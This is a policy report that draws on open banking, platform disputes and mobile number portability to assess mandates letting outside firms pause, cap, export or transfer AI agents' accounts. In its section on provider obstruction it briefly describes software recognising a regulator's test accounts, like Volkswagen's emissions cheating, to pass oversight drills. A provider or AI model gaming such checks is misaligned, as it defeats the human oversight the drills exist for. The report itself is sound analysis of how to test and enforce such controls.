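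Most users seem to have used open banking for one specific task, since only about 1.5% of customers used both data sharing and payments in March 2025. Many probably came across it as a button on a tax or shopping page. Joachim (2025), in *2 Billion API calls and 15 Million users*, calls it part of everyday life for millions of people "whether they realise it or not". This may explain why the Swedish firms met so many customers who had never heard of open banking, even though Forrester expected Sweden to have the highest share of users in Europe by 2027.

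### Europe's missing user count

No comparable count seems to exist for the EU. The commonly quoted figure of about 64 million European users by 2024 is a forecast from the market research company Juniper Research. Statista's *Number of open banking users worldwide in 2020* (2021) lists 12.2 million users in 2020, rising to 63.8 million in 2024. The consultancy EY repeated the forecast and described it as only a quarter of the banking population.

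The forecast's target date has passed, but there appears to be no measured total to compare it with. When the European Commission assessed PSD2 in 2023, it found so little data on the use of payment initiation in the EU that it used British figures instead. It had better evidence on firms than on customers, and it warned that growth after PSD2 did not prove that PSD2 had caused the growth.

UK data allow a rough check of Juniper's figure for Europe. The nine British banks had 12.1 million connections at the end of 2024. If Juniper's figure included the UK, the other countries would have needed about 52 million users in total. The EU has more than six times the UK's population, so its use per person would have to be about two-thirds of the British level. That is plausible, but public figures don't show whether it happened.

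### Australia's Consumer Data Right

Australia also chose a single official standard, but few people used its scheme, the Consumer Data Right, in the early years. The scheme began with the four largest banks in July 2020 and now covers other banks and energy companies. Customers can have their data sent to firms accredited by the competition regulator, through interfaces that follow a government body's standards.

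Accenture's *Consumer Data Right Strategic Review* (2024) found that only 0.31% of Australian bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. It put the British figure at 12.7%, according to FST Media's *Four years in, CDR uptake remains ‘disappointingly low’*. In 2023, 51% of arrangements lapsed or were withdrawn by customers, and the average arrangement lasted about five months. Some customers may have needed the service only once, perhaps for a loan application, but Accenture thought it more likely that the services were not useful enough to keep. Five firms held about three-quarters of the arrangements that Accenture could trace.

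The Australian Banking Association, whose members wanted cheaper and simpler duties, commissioned that review, but the government reached a similar conclusion. In an August 2024 speech published by the Australian Treasury, the responsible minister, Stephen Jones, called the scheme "a good idea, badly executed" and announced a reset. He drew on a separate review by Heidi Richards, which confirmed that uptake was low and found that costs had far exceeded the original estimates.

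One reason for the low uptake is that accredited firms could read account data but not make payments or change anything in the account. In the UK, payments drove much of the growth. Australians already had PayTo, which lets businesses collect payments from bank accounts with the customer's approval, so even a right to initiate payments would have faced competition. New Zealand's scheme, also called the Consumer Data Right, does include payments. *Uptake of Consumer Data Right* (2026), from the country's business ministry, MBIE, reports more than 666,000 payment requests in October 2026, up about 10% from September.

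Strict privacy rules also discouraged firms from using the Australian scheme. Consent had to be specific and time-limited, with a 12-month maximum for consent to use data. When consent ended, the firm generally had to delete or anonymise the data and anything derived from them. A lender that had combined a customer's transactions with its own records might struggle to separate them. A firm that scraped the same data with the customer's password had to follow only the ordinary privacy law, which was less strict and did not cover many small businesses. The Australian Treasury concluded that the scheme's stronger protections had favoured other methods that were often less safe.

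Many customers started the consent process but did not finish it, and some gave up at the bank's sign-in stage. Those who finished often found a budgeting service no better than one they could get elsewhere. Banks had little reason to make the process pleasant or to advertise it. According to Accenture, 97% of the surveyed banks' spending on the scheme went to compliance, which left little for services of their own.

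The 2024 figures now understate use of the scheme. Since the reset, the government has simplified the consent rules. In July 2026, the competition regulator reported more than 1.3 million users, about 135% more than a year earlier (Cyber Daily, *Open banking expands as non-bank lenders join Consumer Data Right*, 2026). That is roughly 6% of Australian adults after six years, a level the UK reached in about three, although the two countries count users differently. Dunkerley's industry speech *The year that CDR got real* (2025) described bank data reaching the accounting software of thousands of small businesses, a use also seen in Britain.

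Third parties in Australia still cannot act on an account. Parliament passed a law in August 2024 that would let them make payments, update details, or open, close and switch accounts. By May 2026 no minister had activated the power for any type of action, according to Harrison (2026), in *Australia opens the next chapter of consumer data rights*. At the event Harrison describes, a commissioner from the competition regulator admitted that screen scraping "can still be easier" than following the scheme's rules.

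### What carries over to AI accounts

A spending limit is the control closest to what bank customers used. UK payments grew because a shop or tax office offered open banking to people who already had a bill to pay. People might similarly accept a limit if their bank offered one the first time an agent asked to pay, but few would go looking for a monitoring firm. In Brazil, Nubank, an online bank with millions of customers, held about a third of all data-sharing consents in July 2024, partly because it built overdraft alerts and a view of other accounts into its app. The teacher's bank may therefore be a more likely authorised third party than a small independent firm. PayTo suggests that demand could be weak, though, since people who can already cap an agent's spending through their card or bank may see no need for another cap.

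The precedent is much less useful for a pause. PSD2's two services read accounts and start payments, and neither lets an outsider stop a payment that someone else has ordered. The technical rules would also work badly for a monitoring firm. If it could check the teacher's agent only four times a day, the agent could order the second railcard at 11 p.m. and finish long before the next check. The provider would instead have to send the firm each action as it happened.

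Automatic expiry also causes a problem for the pause. A customer will probably notice when a budgeting app's permission lapses, because the figures are old, but when a monitoring firm's permission lapses, nothing looks different until the agent does something wrong and nobody stops it. A regulator might still want permissions to expire, because people forget which firms they have given access, but the provider would need to warn the user clearly beforehand. The firm might also keep the ability to pause the agent for a while after its right to read the account has ended.

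Monthly activity would also be a worse measure of success than how many users have a working permission in place and how quickly the agent stops in tests. A bank payment is useful each time someone makes one, but the ability to pause an agent may be worth having even if nobody needs it all year.

Australia's experience is most relevant to export. Users can already paste a summary of their memory from one assistant into another in a few minutes, without an official interface. If a mandate made the receiving company delete everything derived from an official export, but left pasted text under ordinary privacy law, companies would keep encouraging users to paste. They would also have a practical excuse, since an assistant may not be able to separate imported memories from its own conclusions after merging them. The Australian Treasury prefers a stronger general privacy law that covers data however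 a company obtained it.

The British figures provide no direct evidence on account transfers, because a customer who connects a budgeting app keeps her account at the same bank. Australia's law provides for switching, but after nearly two years nobody could use that provision.

Applying this approach to AI assistants also depends most on the choice between one standard and many. A handful of providers have most of the users, so a third party could manage connections to five or six of them without an aggregator. A regulator could also order those providers to fund one standards body, as the British authority did with nine banks. But assistant data would be harder to standardise than bank data. A balance or a payment means much the same at every bank, while one assistant's "memory" may be a short list of facts and another's a searchable archive of old chats. It would be much simpler to agree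 on a common standard for pausing an agent, setting a cap and reporting what the agent did than on one for everything an assistant stores about its user.

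## How did the firms that had to open up resist?

Banks had little to gain from open banking, because they had to build interfaces for firms that wanted some of their business and PSD2 gave them no way to charge for it. Most complied eventually, but many were late and some of the interfaces worked badly. An AI provider might use similar methods, or those that Apple, Google and Amazon use now, if a regulator made it open the retired teacher's account to her monitoring firm.

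### Access without a fee

Banks put the one-off cost of building the interfaces at more than €2 billion, according to the European Commission, which had assumed in 2013 that the extra cost would be limited. The Commission also cites an estimate of almost 19 million open banking users across Europe in 2021. These figures imply that banks spent over €100 per user, excluding running costs. Both figures are uncertain, because the banks had a reason to report a high cost and the user count comes from a market research company.

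Outside firms also generate a lot of traffic. In November 2022, Barclays' interface handled about 200 million successful requests, while its website had 9.7 million visits. The two numbers aren't equivalent, because an app may send several requests to refresh one account, but the bank pays to handle both the requests and the visits.

Banks told the Commission that they had no incentive to offer the best possible interface because they had to provide access for free. Their other interfaces are consistent with this. By March 2022, about half of the interfaces banks offered were unrelated to PSD2 or account reporting. They covered areas such as foreign exchange, investments and digital identity, where no rule required an interface and banks could charge for one.

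The European Commission kept access free anyway. In its replies to the EU's Court of Auditors, it argued that each bank has a monopoly on its own customers' data, so a bank that could set its own price might charge enough to keep other firms out. The Commission's separate proposal on sharing other kinds of financial data, FIDA, would allow charges, provided that the companies holding and using the data agree on them jointly and that they are reasonable and directly related to supplying the data.

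### Late starts

UK Open Banking was due to begin on 13 January 2018, but only four of the nine banks were ready: Allied Irish Bank, Danske, Lloyds and Nationwide. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued formal directions to the other five (Barclays, Bank of Ireland, HSBC, RBS and Santander), with new deadlines ranging from weeks to about a year away. It did not declare the whole programme complete until September 2024.

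Lateness alone doesn't prove resistance, because the banks were connecting new interfaces to old systems, and some had more brands and more old systems than others. But a late bank risked little, because at that time the CMA could order a bank to comply and take it to court but could not fine it for breaking a market order.

Banks in the rest of the EU had until March 2019 to offer a test version of their interfaces. Tink, a Swedish aggregator with an interest in the result, checked 442 banks in ten countries and found that 41% had missed the deadline.

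### Extra steps at sign-in

A bank controls the screen where its customers approve a competitor's access. Some banks used that screen to ask customers to confirm consent they had already given to the other firm. Others made customers prove their identity twice for one payment or type in their own account number. Some sent customers to a web page that required a password, although they normally opened the bank's app with a fingerprint.

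In June 2020 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, published an opinion on which of these practices broke the rules. Sending customers to the bank to sign in was acceptable in itself, but it became an obstacle if the bank offered no other method and made the process harder than it normally was for its customers.

Repeated login is a less clear case of resistance because regulators created the requirement. PSD2's technical rules demanded a full sign-in whenever someone opened an account online, with an exemption that let a bank ask only once every 90 days. Banks could choose whether to use the exemption, and some didn't. Budgeting apps were hardly worth using with those banks because every update needed a new sign-in. Even at 90 days, a customer who linked accounts at four banks had to sign in about 16 times a year. The EU amended the rules in 2022,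 and since July 2023 banks have had to apply the exemption to licensed account information services. The interval is also now 180 days, which has halved the number of these sign-ins.

### Interfaces that failed

Third-party firms complained to the Commission about unreliable interfaces and missing data. Some also said that banks blocked them even when the customer had consented. Another complaint was that banks could take a long time to reply to fault reports, and even longer to fix the faults.

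Many firms went back to the customer website, which the rules allowed as a fallback if the dedicated interface wasn't working properly. That annoyed the banks, which had paid for a little-used interface and still had to handle the firms' traffic on their websites. In the Commission's consultation, 65% of respondents agreed that PSD2 had helped make data sharing safe, but only 29% thought its open banking rules had succeeded, and 45% thought they had not.

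France FinTech's *[Study] API performance* (2024) found that only 44% of the payments that outside firms started through French banks' interfaces were accepted, and it linked the low rate partly to the complicated steps and security measures that customers faced. Four payment firms commissioned the study. Some of the payments must have failed for ordinary reasons, such as customers changing their minds. The study also found gaps in how banks announced changes to their interfaces and published performance data.

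The UK banks' failure rate of under 1% measures whether the bank's server answered a request, whereas the French study measured whether the payment was accepted. The UK rate looks far better, but an interface could answer every request promptly and half the customers could still give up at the sign-in page.

### Security as a reason to refuse

Before PSD2, German banks used shared standard terms that forbade customers to enter their PIN and one-time codes on other companies' websites. This affected Sofort, a service that let shoppers pay straight from a bank account and needed those details to work. The banks defended the terms as a security measure. In 2016 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that the terms illegally restricted competition and were not necessary for the banks' security.

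PSD2 then removed the blanket ban but still let banks refuse particular requests. Refusals on security grounds are the hardest for outsiders to judge, because the bank holds most of the evidence and sometimes has a good reason.

### Why obstacles lasted, and the EU's new rules

The EBA's opinions were not binding, so it was up to each bank's national regulator to get obstacles removed. In February 2021 the EBA asked those regulators to act against banks that kept obstacles in place after the end of April, with fines if necessary. When the Commission reviewed PSD2 in 2023, it thought the situation had improved, but firms were still regularly reporting obstacles. It blamed uneven national enforcement and a law that was not specific enough about how well an interface had to perform or what data it had to return. Nobody collected comparable figures across the EU, so a regulator could not easily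 tell a bad interface from an average one.

In June 2023 the Commission proposed replacement rules that try to fix this, a Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive. The proposed regulation lists prohibited obstacles, including extra consent checks, extra registration, and making customers type in their account numbers. It also sets more detailed performance requirements and gives regulators a legal basis for collecting data on how open banking works. Because it is a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state.

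Each bank would also have to offer a permission dashboard, a page that lists the firms with access to a customer's accounts and lets her withdraw or restore that access. This would help someone who has forgotten which apps she connected. But the bank designs the page, so a regulator would need to check that it doesn't nudge her into cutting off the bank's competitors.

The Commission again declined to impose a single technical standard. It argued that a single standard would force banks to pay to rebuild working interfaces, and that existing standards had largely converged. One industry group claimed to account for 80% of open banking interfaces.

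The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, reached a provisional agreement on the package in November 2025. The rules do not bind banks yet, and because of a long transition period they are unlikely to apply before late 2027, almost ten years after PSD2 took effect.

### JPMorgan's fees

The United States tried to ban fees too, and a large bank began charging them while the ban was in dispute. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give customers their own data on request. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finished its rule in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, banks with at least $850 million in assets would have to make 24 months of transactions, along with account terms and other details, available electronically to customers and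 to third parties they authorised. The rule generally prohibited fees and required the largest banks to comply by April 2026.

Forcht, a bank in Kentucky, sued over the CFPB's data-sharing rule along with two banking groups. Opponents argued that Congress meant to give data to consumers, and that the law did not cover commercial third parties such as aggregators, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees*. They also argued that sharing on this scale put the data at risk. The Consumer Bankers Association told the CFPB that it supported customers' access to their own information but thought the rule went well beyond the statute. When it wrote the rule, the CFPB warned that banks might limit sharing to protect their market position and that third parties might collect too much data, in a passage quoted in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA AELP Comment on PFDR Reconsideration*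 (2025).

The CFPB's new leadership first asked the court to strike the rule down. In July 2025, when the rule seemed likely to be thrown out, JPMorgan told aggregators that it would charge them for data. Later that month the CFPB instead asked the court to pause the case while it rewrote the rule. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) suggests that lobbying by aggregators and other financial technology companies, alarmed by the proposed fees, may have been part of the reason. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Seeks Comments on Bank Fees as Consumer-Data Rule Reworked* (2025) reports that in August the CFPB asked for views on whether it could legally prohibit such charges.

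JPMorgan based its case on the volume of requests. CNBC reported on a memo in which the bank counted 1.89 billion requests from aggregators in June 2025 and said that customers had initiated only 13% of them to make a transaction. The rest were mostly automatic. This matters for the teacher because her monitoring firm would check on her agent while she slept, so almost none of its requests would come from her directly. A fee per request would cost the firm more than it would cost a rival provider that collected her data once.

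CNBC reported in November 2025 that JPMorgan had signed paid agreements with the aggregators responsible for more than 95% of the data requests it received, after lowering its initial prices in negotiations. The CFPB had not yet settled whether banks may charge for this access. The court had suspended the compliance dates of the CFPB's data-access rule on 29 October, according to the agency's *Personal financial data rights*.

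In August 2026 the CFPB sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review, usually one of the last steps before publication for comment. These reviews normally take no more than 90 days, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026), but publication would only start another round of comments. Experts quoted in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) expect another lawsuit, from either the banks or the financial technology companies, depending on how the proposal handles fees.

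Lawyers cited in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* say banks' attempts to keep AI agents out of customer accounts may also end in court.

### Apple and Google in Europe

Apple and Google have resisted the Digital Markets Act mainly with arguments about privacy, security and innovation. In 2025 the European Commission issued two decisions on how Apple must let other companies' devices, such as smartwatches, work with the iPhone. Apple has asked the EU's General Court to rule on whether the article of the Act behind those decisions is lawful, and the case was still pending when the Commission published its annual report in May 2026.

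The dispute reached AI assistants in June 2026. Google objected that sharing search data with other companies' AI services would endanger users' privacy. Apple postponed the European launch of its new Siri AI service, saying that the Commission had given it too little guidance on how to comply.

Rita Wezembeek, a director in the Commission's digital department, gave the Commission's answer in *Google, Apple need to preserve AI assistant choice, senior EU official says* (Crofts, 2026). She called the security objection a "non-argument" because the Act already lets companies take the steps they need to protect their systems and users. Contracts would also prevent companies that received search data from reconstructing anyone's search history. On Siri, she said Apple had wanted a "regulatory holiday", a period without enforcement in which competitors could not have established their own assistants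 on the iPhone. The Commission adopted its Android decision against Google the following month.

Apple's delay put pressure on the regulator in a way that no British bank could, because a bank can't withhold current accounts from the country that regulates it. A technology company can launch a product everywhere else and leave European customers wondering why they don't have it. The company's reasons for the delay may be genuine, but outsiders will struggle to tell.

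### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has no legal duty to admit shopping agents, and its dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows how an incumbent acts without one. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon in the customer's own account. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when the agent was shopping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). That motive is plausible, since Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, and an agent that goes straight to the requested item is of little value to advertisers.

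In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company had kept accessing Facebook accounts with the users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court suspended the order.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the result depended on how the assistant works. It sends screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court therefore held that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, with the agent's help, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian anti-hacking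 laws. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing. The judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's attempt to undo the ruling.

Amazon then turned to contract claims, which the ruling had left open. Its amended complaint, filed on 21 September, relied on its terms of use and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised features of Amazon's pages (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity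 back to court*). Meta has said that Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling would give the teacher's monitoring firm little protection in the United States. The firm's own servers would have to contact the AI provider's servers, because her computer may be off when the firm needs to pause the agent. That makes the firm's position more like Power Ventures's than Perplexity's. Without a mandate or the provider's agreement, the firm would probably be open to the kind of hacking claim that Amazon lost.

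### What an AI provider could do

An AI provider that had to accept outside control could use most of these methods. A regulator could test whether the control worked and compare the result with what the provider offered its own users, without needing to prove that the provider meant to obstruct anyone.

| Method | What the provider might do | Controls most exposed | How a regulator could detect it |
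|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Release the simple controls on time and leave the rest "in testing" | Transfer | Test each control on its own deadline |
| Friction | Add warnings, sign-ins and short permissions | All four | Compare how many users finish with the rate for the provider's other connections |
| Poor interface | Offer a pause that misses scheduled tasks, or an export without memory | Pause, export | Use test accounts with known tasks and data |
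| Fees | Charge for every request | Pause, spending limit | Compare prices with costs and with what business customers pay |
| Security refusals | Reject a firm because of a vaguely described risk | Export, transfer | Ask for the evidence, and check whether the provider accepts the same risk from its partners |
| Withdrawal | Remove a feature, or launch it only in other countries | Spending limit | Compare the service before and after, and across countries |

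A provider has little commercial reason to block a pause, since the teacher's agent will be back at work in the morning, so neglect is more likely than sabotage. A bank soon hears from customers when payments fail, but people use the pause so rarely that a fault could go unnoticed for months. The regulator would have to run drills. For example, it could open 200 accounts, schedule a purchase in each and have an authorised firm send the pause just before the order. It could then measure how many agents stopped and how quickly, and repeat the drill with the provider's own pause button. The drills would need to look like ordinary use. Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and software could recognise a regulator's test account more easily.

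Spending limits could cost a provider money if it earned a commission on purchases. The likely loophole is which charges count towards the limit. A provider could apply a £600 limit to card payments but not to subscriptions or its own computing charges, and every request from the monitoring firm would still succeed. The regulator could detect this with test purchases, but it would miss any type of charge it didn't think to test.

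Exports are easier to check. The regulator can tell the assistant 50 invented facts, request the export and count how many it contains. That would catch missing memories and damaged files, but not conclusions the provider had drawn about the user and never shown her. Finding those would require access to the provider's systems.

A provider risks losing a customer in a transfer, and a transfer also gives it the best excuses for delay. If the teacher's move stalls, the old provider can blame the new one, and both can blame her email company for not accepting the new sign-in. To find out which company caused the delay, a regulator would need a time-stamped record of the move from each of them. The British banks did not have this problem, because they didn't depend on a rival to complete the work.

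Zhang and Xu point out that when a platform refuses access on security grounds, the same technical restriction can protect users and exclude competitors. Their economic model compares leaving the final decision to the platform, leaving it to the user, and using a certification scheme under which the platform could not refuse an approved agent merely because it was automated. In the model, certification reduces the losses from both unfair exclusion and unsafe access, but the simulations are illustrative and do not estimate any real dispute. Certification would at least make refusals easier to investigate, since a provider that rejected a certified monitoring firm would have to identify something the certifier had missed.

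Warnings may be the hardest method to police, because a warning that deters users can also be true. "This company will be able to see what your assistant does and stop it at any time" accurately describes what the teacher wants. If nine in ten users finish connecting a calendar but only three in ten finish connecting a monitoring firm, the regulator has a reason to investigate, although some of those who stopped will have read the warning and sensibly changed their minds.

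## What did number portability do to prices and switching?

Number portability offers much more evidence than open banking about what happens when a mandate makes leaving easier, because customers who use open banking stay with their banks. Singapore introduced portability for mobile phones in 1997, and dozens of countries followed. Before portability, people who changed operator had to give everyone a new number, and businesses also had to reprint their stationery and risk losing calls.

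### How a number moves

In the United States, a customer who wants to keep her number starts with the new operator. The FCC, the telecoms regulator, advised customers in *What is wireless local number portability* to bring a recent bill, because the name and address have to match the old operator's records. The new operator confirms her identity and sends the old one a porting request. The old operator can't refuse a valid request, even if she owes it money, according to the FCC's *Porting*. The operators coordinate the change through a central database. The process usually takes two or three hours, according to Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu's *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (2025).

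With a shared database, a phone number is no longer tied to the company that serves it. Until 1993, the three digits after 800 in an American toll-free number identified the long-distance company, so a business that switched companies lost its number. According to Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* (2007), a new switching system then let local networks send calls for any toll-free number to any long-distance company.

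In the UK, a customer changing mobile operators starts with the old one, a process the trade news site ISPreview calls "donor led". The retired teacher would ask her old operator for a porting authorisation code and give it to the new one, which uses it to start the transfer. The code shows that the request came from her account, which offers some protection against thieves who try to take over other people's numbers.

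Most operators used to give out the code only by phone, and many used the call to try to persuade the customer to stay. The UK regulator Ofcom reported in *End it with a text* (2019) that 31% of people who switched had found it difficult to cancel their old service. Ofcom had considered a one-stop process run by the new operator, which it estimated in *‘Text-to-switch’ plans for mobile customers* would cost the industry £87 million over ten years, compared with £44 million for sending the code by text. Customers who had kept their number in an earlier switch were also more likely to say they would use the text (78%) than the one-stop process (66%).

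Ofcom chose a system that lets customers switch by text message. Since July 2019, mobile operators have had to text residential customers their switching code within a minute of a request. The old operator still has to act first, but customers no longer have to speak to it. Moving a memory or chat history between AI assistants also usually starts with the old provider, but no rule requires it to respond within a minute.

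### Why prices could go either way

Suppose changing her number would cost the teacher £60 in time and trouble. Once she has signed up, her operator can charge her up to £5 a month more than its rivals for a year before leaving becomes worthwhile. Operators know they can earn this extra £60, so they all offer cheap deals to win her as a customer. If they compete hard enough, the early discount also comes to about £60. Portability removes the later surcharge, but it also removes the reason for the discount, so over two years she might pay the same as before.

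The effect is harder to predict when a company has to charge old and new customers the same price. Viard explains that such a company has to balance making money from captive customers against attracting new ones. In a fast-growing market, where new customers matter more, portability could therefore raise prices. Portability also makes a rival's customers easier to win, so a company can attract them with a smaller discount. But customers who expect to be locked in are less tempted by a low price. Portability makes them more responsive, which gives companies a reason to cut prices.

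*Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2010) gives two more reasons why prices might rise. Operators may pass on the cost of the porting system. Callers may also no longer be able to tell which network a number belongs to, so an operator could charge more for connecting calls to its customers without putting callers off.

Chile's experience fits the theory well. After a 2012 reform let mobile customers keep their numbers and leave without contract restrictions, average prices fell by 7.2%, according to *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry*. Discounts for new customers also shrank, as expected if those customers became harder to lock in. Because the reform also removed contract restrictions, portability may not explain the whole fall in prices.

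### What happened to prices

Prices fell in most of the markets economists studied. Park's *The economic impact of wireless number portability* (2011) estimated the effect on American plans of different sizes. Cho, Ferreira and Telang's *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (2013) used data from 47 operators in 15 EU countries.

| Study | Market | Change in prices |
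|---|---|---|
| Viard | US toll-free numbers, 1993 | Down 4.4% on contracts that bundled toll-free with other calls |
| Park | US mobile, 2003 | Down 0.97% on light plans, 4.84% on medium plans and 6.81% on heavy plans |
| Chen and colleagues | US mobile, 2003 | Down 5.4% |
| Cho and colleagues | Mobile in 15 EU countries, 1999–2006 | Down at least 4.15% |
| Lyons | Mobile in 30 countries, 1999–2006 | Down 7.7–9.0% at first and 12.4–14.5% in the long run, but only where porting had to finish within five days |

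Viard's study gives the most convincing evidence that portability caused prices to fall, because it has a control group. AT&T sold large businesses contracts that bundled several kinds of call, some with toll-free numbers and some without. The prices of contracts without toll-free numbers didn't change significantly after portability, so a general fall in telephone prices is an unlikely explanation. Toll-free calls made up an average of 31% of the contracts that Viard studied, so the 4.4% fall implies a fall of about 14% in the price of toll-free service itself. Viard found a similar fall where AT&T and its competitor MCI sold the service separately.

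AT&T had also cut the price of contracts with toll-free numbers by 3.4% between the regulator's decision in August 1991 and the start of portability in May 1993, in addition to the 4.4%. Customers could have had the lower prices sooner, because the technology was available in 1987, but a court had ruled that AT&T owned the rights to it, which delayed portability by six years.

The American mobile studies rest on a weaker comparison, because every major market introduced portability on the same day, 24 November 2003, which left no city to serve as a control. Chen and colleagues used advertised plan prices from January 2003 to June 2004, allowing for minutes, contract length and a steady trend over time. The price cut they found looks real, but its size depends heavily on the months included. Their estimate is 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract, but it falls to 2.1% if they leave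 out the first two months and the last one.

The saving Park found varied widely around the average, from 19 cents a month on the lightest plans to $10.29 on the heaviest. In an earlier version of *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, Park suggested that operators had been charging more to groups of customers who found it harder to switch. People who made a lot of calls probably had more contacts to notify about a new number, so they had more to gain from portability.

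Cho and colleagues estimated that European consumers gained at least €2.15 each per quarter from number portability, or €880 million a quarter across the 15 countries. This was about 15% of the total gain to mobile customers over the period, most of which came from other causes, such as better networks and falling costs.

Abolfathi found that industry-wide profitability rose after portability. Abolfathi argues that when switching is hard, operators sell basic plans cheaply and hope to move people to more expensive ones later, and that portability makes this strategy less attractive, which ends a price war over the basic plans. This would tend to raise average prices, which is difficult to reconcile with the table, though profits can also grow while prices fall if costs fall faster or people use their phones more.

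### Five days

Lyons's result matters most for anyone designing a mandate. The study tracks average revenue per minute of calls, a rough measure of price, in 30 countries from 1999 to early 2006. It groups the countries with portability by the official time limit for moving a number, which was two hours in Ireland and Australia, one day in Greece, 20 days in Portugal and 30 days in France.

Where the limit on porting time was five days or less, prices fell, and the full effect took about a year to appear. Where the limit was longer, Lyons found no significant change in prices. The estimated effect was slightly positive at some points after the launch and slightly negative at others. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

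The study can't show that five days is the critical point, because Lyons chose that cutoff to split the data into two groups of roughly equal size. Lyons also used official targets for porting times, since most countries did not publish actual times, and had no usable data on the fees that some operators charged for porting. Governments chose their own limits, and a regulator that insisted on fast porting may also have been tougher on operators in other ways.

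Other evidence supports the general finding. In the United States, mobile numbers transferred within hours and prices fell. Cho and colleagues' European average probably combines fast and slow countries. Among the EU countries with a recorded limit in Lyons's data, eight allowed five days or less for a transfer, and six allowed longer.

The UK's early experience suggests that customers are more likely to keep their numbers when porting is faster. Lyons cites research by the consultancy NERA, which found that porting a number originally took 25 days on average. In the first two years, only 12% of residential customers who switched operator kept their number, far fewer than forecast. When the average wait fell to five days, the share rose to about 18%. Among businesses that switched, about half kept at least some of their numbers when porting was slow, and about 80% did so after it sped up.

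Even then, more than four in five residential switchers gave up their number. Some may not have known they could keep it, and others may not have cared. Lyons also cites a study by another consultancy, Ovum, which put the practical upper limit on porting time at two days and found that very short porting times did not necessarily attract more users. So cutting the wait from a month to a week probably matters more than cutting it from a day to an hour.

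Large operators have a reason to delay both the start of portability and individual transfers. Keller, Miller and Wei, in *A Steady State Approach to a Network Externality Market With Switching Costs* (2010), attribute three postponements of American mobile portability to strong resistance from incumbents afraid of losing market share. In their data from 52 countries, operators started cutting prices about six months before portability began, possibly to sign customers to long contracts while switching was still difficult.

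### Which operators gained customers

In the United States, customers moved towards better networks. Chen and colleagues compared Verizon and AT&T, which had the highest and lowest satisfaction ratings among the national operators in a 2003 Consumer Reports survey. The two cut their prices by almost the same amount, 5.6% and 5.7%. Verizon's average share across 25 metropolitan areas rose by 1.3 percentage points to 32.5%, while AT&T's fell by 4.2 points to 15.2%. Before portability, AT&T's customers may have put up with poor reception to keep their numbers. But reception may not account for all of the loss, because AT&T's mobile business also had a troubled upgrade of its customer-service software at about the time portability began, and it agreed in February 2004 to sell itself to Cingular.

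The evidence on whether large operators cut prices more than small ones is mixed. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in a simple comparison, but a popular operator can charge more because its service is good, which hides the pressure to cut. They therefore estimated each operator's market share from a historical accident, whether it was operating in the territory of the local telephone company it descended from, after the 1984 break-up of the Bell System. On this estimate, an operator with a market share about 18 percentage points larger than another's cut its prices by about 6.4% more.

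Keller and colleagues found the opposite in international data that they describe as preliminary, with market leaders cutting prices less than other operators did. They argue that a price cut costs a leader money on every customer who would have stayed anyway, while a small operator has fewer of those customers and more to gain from people who are waiting to leave the leader.

Portability didn't reliably help small operators grow into serious competitors. *The Asymmetric Impact of Customer Information Portability on Service Competition* (Wei and Zhu, 2018) used data on 218 operators in 52 countries and found that small operators gained market share, but mostly from pay-as-you-go customers, who are worth less. Large operators kept more of the valuable contract customers and could still charge higher prices. Once customers could keep their numbers when they switched, contracts became more important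 for retaining them.

Hong Kong introduced number portability in March 1999. Shi, Chiang and Rhee found in *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (2006) that prices fell but that the policy may have sped up market concentration. Calls within a network were cheaper than calls between networks, so customers of the biggest network could call the most people cheaply. Once people could leave a small network without losing their number, more of them had a reason to join a large one.

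### What the text message changed

The UK's 2019 reform shows more clearly how the switching process affects switching, because customers could already keep their numbers and only the process changed. According to Ofcom's *Auto-Switch* (2023), customers completed 3.5 million number transfers in the year before the reform and 4.1 million in the year after. Ofcom had expected about half of the people moving their number to get the transfer code by text or online, but about 71% of requests came that way.

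Many people asked for a code and then stayed, and the number of unused codes rose from about 0.9 million to 1.7 million a year. Ofcom thinks some customers were testing the system or checking whether they were still under contract, while others used the code to negotiate with their current operator. Among out-of-contract customers of four operators, its statistical analysis links the reform to about 4,500 extra people switching and 21,000 extra people signing a new contract with the same operator in the first week. Making it easier to leave can therefore benefit people who stay, but only if they know about the option and their operator believes they might leave.

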